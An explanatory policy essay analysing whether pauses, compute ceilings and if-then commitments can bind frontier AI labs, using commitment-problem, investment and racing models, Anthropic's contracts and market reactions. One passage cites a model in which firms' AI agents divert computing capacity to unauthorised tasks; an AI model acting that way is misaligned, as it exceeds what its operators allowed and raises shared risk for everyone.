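# Whether pause agreements and compute ceilings can bind frontier AI developers

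## The kinds of limit and what makes one credible

Limits on frontier AI development are promises or rules that stop, slow or cap the development of the most capable AI models. They concern the few companies, called frontier developers or labs, that train models at or near that level. The usual list is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with dangers from technology, asked all labs to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks this was clearly because none could be confident that the others would follow. Three years later the request came from within the industry, from Anthropic and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies. The proposals differ in what they would restrict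 and who would impose the limit. With any of them, a limit that everyone welcomes when it is announced may not last once it becomes burdensome.

### What a frontier developer does with compute

Compute means computing power, which comes from specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) sorts a lab's compute into three uses. Inference runs finished models, mostly for paying customers. Capability research trains stronger models and runs the experiments that find better methods. Safety research tries to make models less likely to cause harm by aligning their goals with what developers intend, working out what happens inside them, and testing them. All three use the same chips, so a lab that wants to do more safety research has to take compute from inference or capability research.

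Outsiders have to estimate the real proportions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of roughly 60 to 40. That estimate does not separate safety from capability. In his scenario for a lab at full speed, Gan explicitly assumes that 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Epoch AI also found that the training run that produces the finished model used only a small share of research compute at all three companies it examined. Frontier labs spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work at scale, and a limit on the size of the final run alone would not restrict most of that work.

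Compute is easier to limit than staff or ideas, because one researcher can carry a new algorithm in their head, while tens of thousands of chips need buildings and power lines. Gan, citing earlier work on compute governance, gives three relevant properties: outsiders can detect compute, monitor its use, and tell training apart from inference. But a limit on only the five best-resourced frontier developers would leave out a great deal of hardware, since Epoch AI estimates that together they used probably less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Any fixed number in a law will also soon be outdated. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly triple its 2025 budget.

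### Five kinds of limit

People use "pause", "cap" and "pacing" loosely. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, complained in August 2026 that "pacing" was so vague that it could mean many different policies. The table distinguishes five kinds of limit. Its examples, apart from the European law, come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of tentative proposals from a forecasting group. The last column draws on Gan's account of what a regulator would have to see.

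| Limit | What it does | Example | What an enforcer must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops a stated part of development, for a time or until a condition holds | Labs must spend all their compute on serving customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Threshold | Sets a level above which legal duties begin | The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations | The operations that go into each model |
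| Ceiling | Sets a level that nobody may exceed | No model above a fixed capability level may do AI research | Which models do the research, and how capable they are |
| Allocation cap | Limits the share of a lab's compute that may go to capability research | At least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves 5 percent | How the lab classifies its compute, and what it publishes |
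| Safety ceiling | Limits the assessed risk a developer may run in a given period | Less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

In Europe, a developer that crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes on testing and reporting duties but can continue. A ceiling at the same number would require it to stop.

A pause rarely stops all of a lab's work. Under the AI Futures Project's version, labs keep earning revenue from their existing models. The group concedes that labs might also stockpile training data and that human researchers would keep making inference more efficient. Gan also studies a variant in which the compute freed by the pause goes to safety research.

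An allocation cap limits an activity's share of compute, so the amount the activity can use still grows as total compute grows. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes this point about safety compute, and it also holds for capability research. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a lab that cuts capability research from 50 percent to 5 percent of its compute will be back to its original amount of research compute in about 20 months.

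The safety ceiling limits the hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Three companies that each used their full allowance would bring the yearly probability to about 30 percent, if their risks simply add. The AI Futures Project admits that its example ceiling is enormously high, and compares it with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that US aviation rules allow. It arrives at such a high ceiling because its example puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if development runs at full speed and about 40 percent under the ceiling, though nobody has measured either number.

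A single lab can adopt most of these limits immediately and on its own. Labs can also adopt them jointly, though Felstead warns that an agreement among competitors to stop developing products might violate US antitrust law. A state can legislate limits. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require some forms of pacing with little setup time, though others may need Congress. Several states can make a treaty, and the same group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Semafor covered in July 2026, calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause. The threshold is the only limit that labs cannot adopt themselves, because it triggers legal duties and so needs the backing of a state or a union of states.

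### The commitment problem

All of these limits can fail because of a problem that is not specific to AI. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the plan that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened and the government's aims are the same. Their plainest example is a flood plain, where the best outcome is that nobody builds. If people believed a government's announcement that it would never pay for dams and levees, they would live elsewhere. But once houses stand there, protecting them is the sensible thing to do. People know this, so they build on the plain, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

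The two-period version fits in a few lines. A government chooses policies π₁ and π₂. People respond with decisions x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂) and x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂), and S measures how well everything turns out. Note that x₁ depends on π₂, because people look ahead. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as settled, and its best choice satisfies

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

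A government that could bind itself at the start would solve a different equation:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The added term is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour, in this case the houses that people do not build because they expect no levees. By the second period that effect is in the past, and a government free to choose again has no reason to count it. Kydland and Prescott insist that short-sightedness is not the cause, since the government weighs the whole future correctly at every date and still ends up with the worse result.

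Suppose a lab promises to stop training if its next model fails a safety test. The promise can benefit the lab right away, because regulators may hold back, worried employees may stay, and a rival may make the same promise. If the model then fails the test, the lab already has these benefits, and stopping would mean losing revenue and perhaps the lead. Continuing may then be the lab's best choice, even if it made the promise in good faith. Rivals and regulators who expect this will discount the promise from the start.

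The government that threatens the lab is in the same position. Suppose it has announced ruinous fines for exceeding a ceiling, and the lab exceeds it anyway. Public services may by then depend on the lab's models, and a foreign competitor may be months behind. The fine would do real damage without undoing the breach, so relenting looks reasonable. A lab that expects the government to relent has little reason to comply. Economists know this problem from other fields, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* includes bank regulation and tax policy among its examples.

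A limit is therefore credible only if the party it binds expects others to enforce it even when enforcement has become burdensome. A sincere announcement is not enough to make it credible.

The standard remedy is to take the later choice away. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes this as following a plan specified in advance, which makes a policymaker's announcements believable. In the flood plain example, a law against building would do this. But a rule helps only if the party it constrains cannot rewrite it, so a published policy that a lab can amend on its own is still discretion. Committing in advance also has a drawback. In Gan's analysis, the same ceiling on risk causes little delay if safety research is productive but can cause years of delay if it is not, and the regulator has to write the rule before knowing which is true.

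### If-then commitments

A rule can allow for uncertainty by specifying contingencies in advance. In AI policy, such rules usually take the form of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are.

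His worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it. Since tests are imperfect, the commitment can take effect when a model comes near the capability.

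Limits that apply only once a threshold is passed are attractive as much for political reasons as for technical ones. People who expect dangerous models next year can sign the same text as people who never expect them, because the second group thinks it will require little of them beyond some testing. The Institute for Progress uses the same approach to make "pacing" specific. It proposes naming the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks, setting thresholds, and encouraging any lab that passes one to move compute and staff to serving customers or to safety work.

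None of this removes the commitment problem. Karnofsky himself does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he looks to regulation in the long run. He also suggests an escape clause that would let a developer stop complying if someone outside the commitment is close to building more capable models. A careful lab would understandably want such a clause, but a close rival is also what makes the promise hard to keep. If the lab itself decides how close is too close, it regains much of the discretion it gave up.

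### Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause

In June 2026, *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the frontier developer Anthropic, set out what a pause would need in order to work. The paper is mainly about recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems designing and building their own successors. For a pause to work, it says, several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

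Favaro and Clark acknowledge that this is hard, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, the inputs have many other uses, and anyone who continues in secret could take the lead. They cite the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that verification is possible in principle, but note that such regimes took decades to build. A single lab could pause immediately, but they think this would mostly change who the front-runner is.

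Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Scientific American found the company short on specifics and quoted a mathematician, Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that the statement is a genuine call to slow down. An expectation is weaker than an obligation, and this one depends on verification systems that do not exist yet. Still, a conditional offer is about the most a lab can make without giving up its competitive position, and rivals and governments can act on a public one.

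A more serious gap is that the conditions include an adjudicator but no penalty. Perhaps the threat that everyone else would resume is meant to be enough, and verification does make that threat possible. But it would do little to deter a lab that had already used months of secret work to get ahead. Felstead does include consequences for defection among the features that might make a pause work.

### Five questions to ask of any limit

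Anthropic's conditions, together with the commitment problem, give anyone who has to draft or judge a limit five things to find out.

1. Does it restrict anything the developer would otherwise do? On September 29, 2026 six companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, observes that the accord sets no penalties and leaves each lab free to choose its research share. Its audits may still lower risk, but in his model it slows nobody down. An allocation cap of 60 percent would be just as idle for a lab that spends 50.

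2. Can others see a breach in time? The detection lag, from the breach to its discovery, has to leave a response window in which someone can still act. In Gan's scenario the climb from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outclasses human scientists takes 18 months at full speed, and the second half of the gain in capability comes in the last three. A quarterly audit that is adequate in the first year could miss that entire second half.

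3. Does a breach cost more than it gains? What counts is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the lab actually pays it. If that chance is one in five, a fine has to exceed five times the gain, and the gain may be leadership of the industry.

4. Will the enforcer act? This is the government's half of the commitment problem, and it depends on who decides and how much room they have. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press risk assessors to find their models safe, and regards a breach of a compute share as more black-and-white than a disputed judgement about risk.

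5. How does it end? Chips keep arriving while a lab waits. With compute doubling every six months, Gan calculates, a lab that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed research programme with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. It can put the difference into safety, or into going faster. The AI Futures Project worries about the second possibility under long international agreements, where a large stock of compute held back from capability research could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves.

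## How one firm responds to an announced limit

A lab orders chips and signs data centre contracts years in advance, so announcing a limit can change what it buys long before the limit is enforced. The simplest case is a firm with no rivals. Every real frontier developer has rivals, and in Gan's calibration they account for most of a lab's incentive to go fast. But even a firm without rivals can respond to the same announcement in two opposite ways, by building less or by hurrying.

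### When a firm buys more compute

Suppose a firm owns an amount K of compute, and the last unit of it earns m(K) a year. That figure falls as K grows, because the firm puts its chips to the best-paying work first. Chips also wear out and go out of date, so each unit loses earning power at a yearly rate δ, and the firm discounts future money at a rate r. What the last unit earns t years from now is worth m(K)·e^(−(r+δ)t) today. Added up over all later years, that comes to

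m(K) / (r + δ).

The firm keeps buying compute while the discounted earnings from another unit exceed its price c. It stops when the two are equal, at m(K) = (r + δ)·c, where m(K) is what the last unit earns in a year. With a discount rate r of 10 percent and a yearly loss δ of 30 percent, the last dollar of compute has to earn 40 cents a year.

Now a government announces a ceiling that will begin in T years, and the firm expects the government to enforce it with probability p. Under enforcement a chip has to go to its next-best use, where it earns a fraction a of what it earned before (a = 0 means that it stands idle). Earnings after year T make up a share e^(−(r+δ)T) of the unit's whole value, and the firm expects to lose p(1 − a) of them. Its rule becomes

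m(K) · [1 − p(1 − a)·e^(−(r+δ)T)] = (r + δ)·c.

Because the bracket is smaller than 1, the last unit has to earn more than before, so the firm buys fewer units. If the ceiling is a year away and the firm gives it a 50 percent chance of taking effect, the required earnings rise from 40 cents to 60 cents if the chips would then stand idle, or to 46 cents if they could move to other work at 60 percent of their earnings.

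The firm changes its chip orders as soon as p changes, which may be years before the ceiling begins. If a minister hints that the date might slip, the firm immediately moves its orders slightly back toward their earlier level. It keeps the chips it already owns, so its stock shrinks only as they wear out.

Real firms adjust less smoothly than this. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI investment and economic growth, includes adjustment costs, which make it hard to expand capacity quickly. An optional part of the model adds uncertainty about how much work AI will be able to automate, and Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to depress investment. But the investor in *GATE* is a benevolent planner who maximises consumption, so we cannot use the model to estimate how far a profit-seeking lab would cut its orders if a ceiling were announced.

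### An illustrative data centre

The rule is easier to follow for one project, with invented figures. A data centre costs $10 billion and earns $3.5 billion at the end of each of four years, after which it is worthless. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those earnings are worth

3.5/1.1 + 3.5/1.1² + 3.5/1.1³ + 3.5/1.1⁴ = 3.18 + 2.89 + 2.63 + 2.39 = $11.09 billion

today. The project gains $1.09 billion, and the firm builds.

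Suppose the ceiling would idle the data centre after year one. Enforcement would then wipe out the last three years of earnings, worth $7.91 billion today. The firm goes ahead only if p × 7.91 is less than 1.09, which means p must be below about 14 percent. If the firm can switch the chips to customer service and keep 60 percent of those earnings, enforcement costs it $3.17 billion, and the threshold rises to about 35 percent.

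The table gives the probability of enforcement above which the project fails, for other dates and other uses of the chips.

| The ceiling begins after | Chips stand idle | Chips keep 60 percent of earnings | Chips keep 80 percent of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 14 percent | 35 percent | 69 percent |
| Year two | 22 percent | 55 percent | Never fails |
| Year three | 46 percent | Never fails | Never fails |

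A firm can think enforcement quite unlikely and still drop the project, because the profit is small compared with what it stands to lose. If the project were more profitable, the firm would drop it only if it thought enforcement much more likely. If the same data centre earned $5 billion a year, the 14 percent in the first row would rise to 52 percent. Long notice also weakens the effect, since a legislature that gives three years' warning will have little effect on orders for chips that last four years.

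These thresholds assume that the firm must decide now or never, but a lone firm can usually wait. If it can build the same data centre a year later, once it knows whether the government has enforced the ceiling, waiting costs it only a year's discount on a modest profit. In the idle case, it then prefers to wait whenever p exceeds about 1.4 percent. A vague announcement can therefore easily delay a lone firm's investment, even when the announcement is too weak to cancel it. A firm that fears a rival will lose much more by waiting.

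Less building is not necessarily a loss to society. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents may divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, which raises the risk of a loss common to all firms. Each owner treats this shared risk as fixed when deciding how much capacity to install. Under his conditions, owners install too much, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. The result can reverse in his two-sector version, where more capacity in one sector makes the AI agents in the other behave better. His model gives a regulator some reason to welcome lower investment, but it does not show how much lower investment should be. A firm may also leave the market altogether. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that strict safety minimums could cut a lone model provider's profit enough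 to drive it out. His model covers ordinary errors, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice, not catastrophes.

### How easily compute changes use

In the example, moving the chips to customers at 60 percent of their earnings raised the threshold from 14 to 35 percent. Whether 60 percent is realistic depends partly on how quickly a research chip could find a paying customer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* quotes Anthropic's share filing, in which the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and internal use. Anthropic adds that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had. This suggests that a research chip could find a customer quickly. But Anthropic also warns in the filing that if its needs change, it may hold leased infrastructure that suits them poorly.

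A result for one data centre may not hold for all of a lab's research chips at once. The same paper reports, from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, that no more than 27 percent of its compute spending went to serving paying customers. If all the rest moved to customers, they would get about 3.7 times as much compute, and the lab would have to cut prices to sell it. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites a Morningstar analyst, Malik Ahmed Khan, who thinks that even a 90 percent price cut would not shrink total spending on AI as long as usage keeps growing at its current pace. But a lone seller that serves 3.7 times as much for the same total revenue earns nothing from the added chips. The 60 percent is plausible for a limit that frees a small part of a lab's compute, but for a full stop to research it depends on demand growing fast.

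Whoever drafts the limit faces a trade-off. If the firm can easily switch compute from research to serving customers, it loses less under the limit and has less reason to fight it. But the firm then keeps building compute capacity, and it can move those chips back to research when the limit ends.

### Hurrying to finish before the date

Resource economists call the opposite response the green paradox, a term from Hans-Werner Sinn. The owner of an oil field who expects a heavy carbon tax in ten years has a reason to pump now, so announcing a climate policy can raise emissions before the policy begins. The owner already has the oil and only chooses when to sell it. A lab is in the same position with its installed chips and with a model that is half trained or finished but not yet released.

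The comparison with oil is imperfect because pumping oil early leaves the owner less to pump later, whereas training a model early uses up only time on the lab's chips. The lab keeps the model, which may help with later research.

Exempting whatever exists when a limit takes effect strengthens the incentive to hurry and can extend it to building data centres. If the $10 billion data centre in the example would cost 15 percent less in a year, a firm facing no limit would wait, because the later project is worth $2.36 billion today and the immediate one only $1.09 billion. If a ceiling exempts every data centre that opens before it begins, building at once is worth $1.09 billion whatever the government does. Waiting is worth $2.36 billion × (1 − p), where p is the probability the firm assigns to enforcement, because enforcement would rule out the later project. The firm therefore builds immediately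 if p exceeds about 54 percent. Without the exemption, the same belief would have kept it from building that year.

How much can a lab hurry? Gan's scenario of an 18-month climb to AI that outclasses human scientists allows a rough answer. With his assumed growth rates filled in, his formula for the length of the climb is

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 · √(0.5/x),

where T is in months and x is the share of compute in capability research. At x = 0.5 it gives 18 months. A lab that raised the share to 75 percent would finish in 15.8 months, and one that cut off every customer and put 95 percent into research would still need 14.6. So such a lab could beat a ceiling that begins in month 16, and it could not beat one that begins in month 12, although it would reach the date with a stronger model than if it had not hurried. The rush is limited because extra compute buys less and less speed, an assumption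 that Gan makes without estimating it. Near the finish the rush is also at its most dangerous. His calibration puts three quarters of the full-speed hazard in the last three months.

An announced limit can lead the same firm to cut some investments and speed up other work. A firm that fears enforcement invests less in projects whose payoff would come mostly after the limit takes effect and be lost to it, such as a data centre with years of earnings ahead. It speeds up work when finishing early would protect the later payoff and it can finish in time with what it already has. A drafter who wants to reduce investment without causing a rush can exempt nothing, give too little notice for firms to act on, or exempt only work finished by the date of the announcement.

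The EU's AI Act contains a temporary exemption of this kind. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but Article 111 gives providers of models already on the market before that day until 2 August 2027 to comply. A lab that released a model in late July 2025 therefore gained two years over one that released it a week later. The Act treats high-risk AI systems more generously. Those on the market before the relevant duties begin generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. For general-purpose models, the exemption only delayed testing and documentation, and the Act lets labs continue above its threshold anyway. That is probably too little to change a training schedule much, whereas an exemption from a hard ceiling would be worth far more.

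### Release dates

The AI Act's exemption depends on when a lab puts a model on the market, which is a different decision from what to build. A lab can release early without buying a single chip. It loses some testing time, and perhaps some customers if the model disappoints. If exempt status is worth E to the lab under enforcement, and an early release costs it C, it releases early when

p · E > C.

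With an exemption, a stronger belief in enforcement makes the firm act sooner, whereas in the data centre example, which had no exemption, it made the firm hold back. If the exemption is worth $600 million and early release costs $150 million, the firm releases early once p passes 25 percent. At a p of 30 percent, it would rush out its model while cancelling the data centre whose chips would stand idle. So a burst of releases before a deadline does not mean that investment is healthy or that the firm doubts the limit.

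A rush of releases before a deadline would be hard to spot, because labs already have strong reasons to release quickly. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A lab without rivals would face less of this pressure, since its customers could not switch to a newer model elsewhere. Share prices also suggest an incentive to release. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases of frontier models and found that the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by about 1 percent over the three trading days around a release. The study measures how investors react to releases in general, with no legal deadline involved. To show that a deadline had caused a rush, someone would have to compare releases before it with the lab's usual pace.

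### What the labs have already signed

Most of a frontier lab's compute comes through multi-year contracts, and how much a limit could still change can be judged from their terms. Anthropic is the best-documented case. The usually quoted estimate of its compute deals, covering those up to August 2026, comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives it as "up to" that sum. In September, Anthropic itself expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, according to a Reuters report on its confidential prospectus, published by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. About 80 percent of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage.

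| Partner | Commitment | Terms reported by CNA |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Neither side can cancel except in a default |
| Google | $111.1 billion to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion to April 2036 | Similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion to May 2033 | Non-cancellable unless Microsoft commits a serious breach |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion to 2029 | Largely cancellable at 90 days' notice |

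The totals have since grown, and they depend on what is counted. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, relaying Fortune's account of the later public prospectus, gives $417 billion in agreements and another $125 to $150 billion in reserved capacity. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. That is consistent with Yeni Şafak's remark that the $417 billion could nearly double if cancellable and planned contracts are included.

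A firm that took a binding ceiling seriously would want the right to cancel these contracts, and Anthropic mostly lacks it. The contracts still shouldn't be read as a bet that no limit will come, because Anthropic may expect to sell the capacity to customers, or may have had no choice. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) argues that suppliers of scarce chips could demand long commitments in exchange for access.

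If a signed contract obliges the firm to pay $8 billion of the $10 billion whether or not it uses the data centre, the firm compares future earnings with only the remaining $2 billion. The first year alone brings in $3.18 billion, so the firm goes ahead with the data centre even if a ceiling is certain to idle it afterwards. A ceiling announced after the contract is signed can still change how the chips are used, but it comes too late to stop them being installed. The xAI deal is the exception, because Anthropic could drop most of it with 90 days' notice and leave the supplier with the empty capacity.

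Fixed costs also make some limits much harder to bear than others. Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default. Payments to SpaceX's AI business (xAI) alone will reach about $3.1 billion a month, or some $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is in place. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* says the company expects that to happen in December 2026. In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute, by Observer's account, and had $4.6 billion in revenue.

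Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that this capital "bets on speed" and keeps the companies from slowing down. That seems right for limits on serving customers, because Anthropic could not pay for its chips without customers. It is less clear for limits on research, because the contracts require Anthropic to pay for the chips but not to train on them. A limit on research becomes harder to sustain over time, as the models on sale age and customers lose interest.

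Signed contracts make a compute ceiling harder to enforce, just as houses built on a flood plain make it harder for a government to refuse flood protection. If labs doubt that the government will enforce the ceiling, they sign contracts and build data centres, and the threat of defaults and idle facilities then gives the government a reason to relent. If they believe it will, they build less, and the government can enforce the ceiling with less economic damage. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. A limit announced before the contracts are signed therefore has a better chance of holding than a stricter one announced afterwards.

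Talk of slowing down has so far shown little sign of reducing spending. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow frontier development. UA.News reports that from about 30 September the company began entering purchase commitments and leases for data centres under its own direction, including a five-year lease with $125.2 billion in payments. Negotiations must have begun earlier, and the company could add compute for customers while slowing its research. Still, the new commitments are what one would expect from a firm that sees no binding limit on its total compute.

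### How markets took the talk of a pause

Share prices could in principle show what investors think p is. On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, chipmakers fell and several of their biggest customers rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that by late morning Nvidia had lost more than 3 percent and an index of semiconductor shares almost 6, while Alphabet had gained almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 and Meta about 1.4. SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 11 percent, according to *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), though OpenAI had also just said it would not go public that year.

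The split between chipmakers and their customers fits the investment rule. A limit on development lowers the value of unsold chips much more than the value of chips that can keep serving customers. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that if progress slowed, the cloud companies could stop building and rely on their existing capacity. Amazon fits this explanation less well, since it is also a large buyer but its shares fell about 1.6 percent.

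Luria also doubted that a slowdown was under way, because no lab had announced a moratorium on training. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that even a pause would not slow the industry's growth by much. Nobody can tell from one day's prices whether investors saw a small chance of a large change, as Luria's view implies, or expected little change even from a real pause, as Brookhart's does.

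Oil had also climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5 percent that day, and Mint's *US market crash* notes that markets expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week.

An event study would try to remove such influences by comparing each share's movement with the movement expected from the wider market. There appears to be no event study of the pause announcements of August to November 2026, and no measurement of their effect on capital spending. Related research suggests that a good event study would be difficult. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which compares market reactions to two Chinese models, found that prices moved almost at once for Kimi K3 but only after several days for DeepSeek R1, and that other important news fell in both periods. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*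 (2026) uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk to test whether investors demand a higher return for bearing it. Its evidence differs across four kinds of risk, and its data end in December 2025, before any of these pauses.

Chip shares fell much further on Friday 4 December 2026, when no pause was in the news. Nvidia lost 9.3 percent, AMD 10 and the data-centre company CoreWeave 14, according to Mint's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Intel shares tumble up to 14%*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, and Nvidia also had problems of its own that week.

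## How rival labs differ from one firm

A lab that slows down while its rivals keep building may lose its market position, a risk that a lone firm does not face. But rivals also watch one another, which under some conditions makes a limit easier to keep.

### What the single-firm model leaves out

The investment rule for a lone firm leaves out the prize for arriving first. Customers and investors favour the leader, so part of what a lab gains from speed comes at its rivals' expense. A limit that slows every lab equally leaves their chances of winning the prize unchanged, while a limit on one lab lowers its chance and raises its rivals' chances. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026), the lab employees who petitioned for a slowdown acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone.

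Rival labs also share the risk of a catastrophe, which would destroy the business of every lab, including the careful ones. But a lab that speeds up counts only the danger to its own business, so it accepts risks that the labs would refuse if they decided together. Each lab will therefore find a ceiling too tight even if it is set at the level that is best for the labs as a group.

Better models also speed up the research that produces the next ones. Gan models an 18-month path to AI that outclasses human scientists, and assumes that the same compute advances research ten times as fast at the end as at the start. Under his formulas, a lab one month behind trails by about 1 percent of the path after the first month and by 25 percent at the end. A month of secret work in breach of a limit would therefore advance a lab much further late in the period than early on.

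Knowledge also leaks between labs, because researchers change employers and rivals study whatever a lab releases. These leaks shorten any lead, so a lab gains less by breaking a limit. A lab that keeps the limit also loses less, since it can pick up some of what the others learn. But the knowledge also reaches labs that the limit does not cover.

Finally, outsiders see the models a lab sells, but its best internal model may be well ahead of those. With one firm, only the regulator has to worry about this gap, but when there are several, each lab also has to guess whether the others have really slowed down, and a lab that wrongly trusts a rival falls behind.

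The formal study of such races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). The paper models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI, each of which can finish sooner by skimping on safety. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when the teams know more about each other.

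The older model's apparent argument against transparency depends on the timing of decisions. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out that each team in that model chooses only once how much safety to give up, so it cannot react when a rival slows down. If labs can observe and respond to each other, learning that a rival has stopped may give them a reason to stop too.

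### Stopping when the rival can see it

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that improve their technology at the same steady speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. A firm's profit π rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development carries a risk of disaster, the hazard λ, which depends on how advanced the leader's technology is. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

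Suppose the rival has already stopped. By continuing for another moment, the firm raises all its future profits by some proportion and puts all of them at risk. It stops when the proportional gain no longer exceeds the hazard:

∂ ln π(t₁, t₂)/∂t₁ ≤ λ(t₁),

where t₁ is its own technology and t₂ its rival's. If another month would add 5 percent to future profits and carries a 4 percent chance of ending them, the firm continues. If the chance is 6 percent, it stops. The discount rate drops out because the gain and the loss both apply to the whole stream of profits.

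In every equilibrium, at least one of the two firms develops the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, where a monopolist is a firm whose rival has made no progress (t₂ = 0). Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist.

The upper bound comes from a firm that is level with its rival and always wrongly believes the rival is about to stop. This firm overestimates what it will gain by continuing, because it expects to pull ahead of a rival that in fact keeps pace. When even this firm would rather stop, the hazard is high enough for rational firms to stop too. If one of them stops at that level, the other sees this at once and does best by stopping too. Both know this in advance, so neither fears that stopping will hand over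 the lead.

The bounds can be far apart. In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for shares of a growing market while the hazard rises exponentially. With mid-range values from the paper's charts, a monopolist would stop after 1.9 units of time, while two rivals could continue until 3.5. The chance of a disaster before they stopped would be about 44 percent for the monopolist and 78 percent for the rivals.

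If rival firms can see exactly what each other is doing, they won't race forever, but the race may still become very dangerous. Below the upper bound, a firm level with its rival would continue even if it saw the rival stop. To make both stop below that bound, a regulator has to change what they earn by continuing.

### Slow news and low trust

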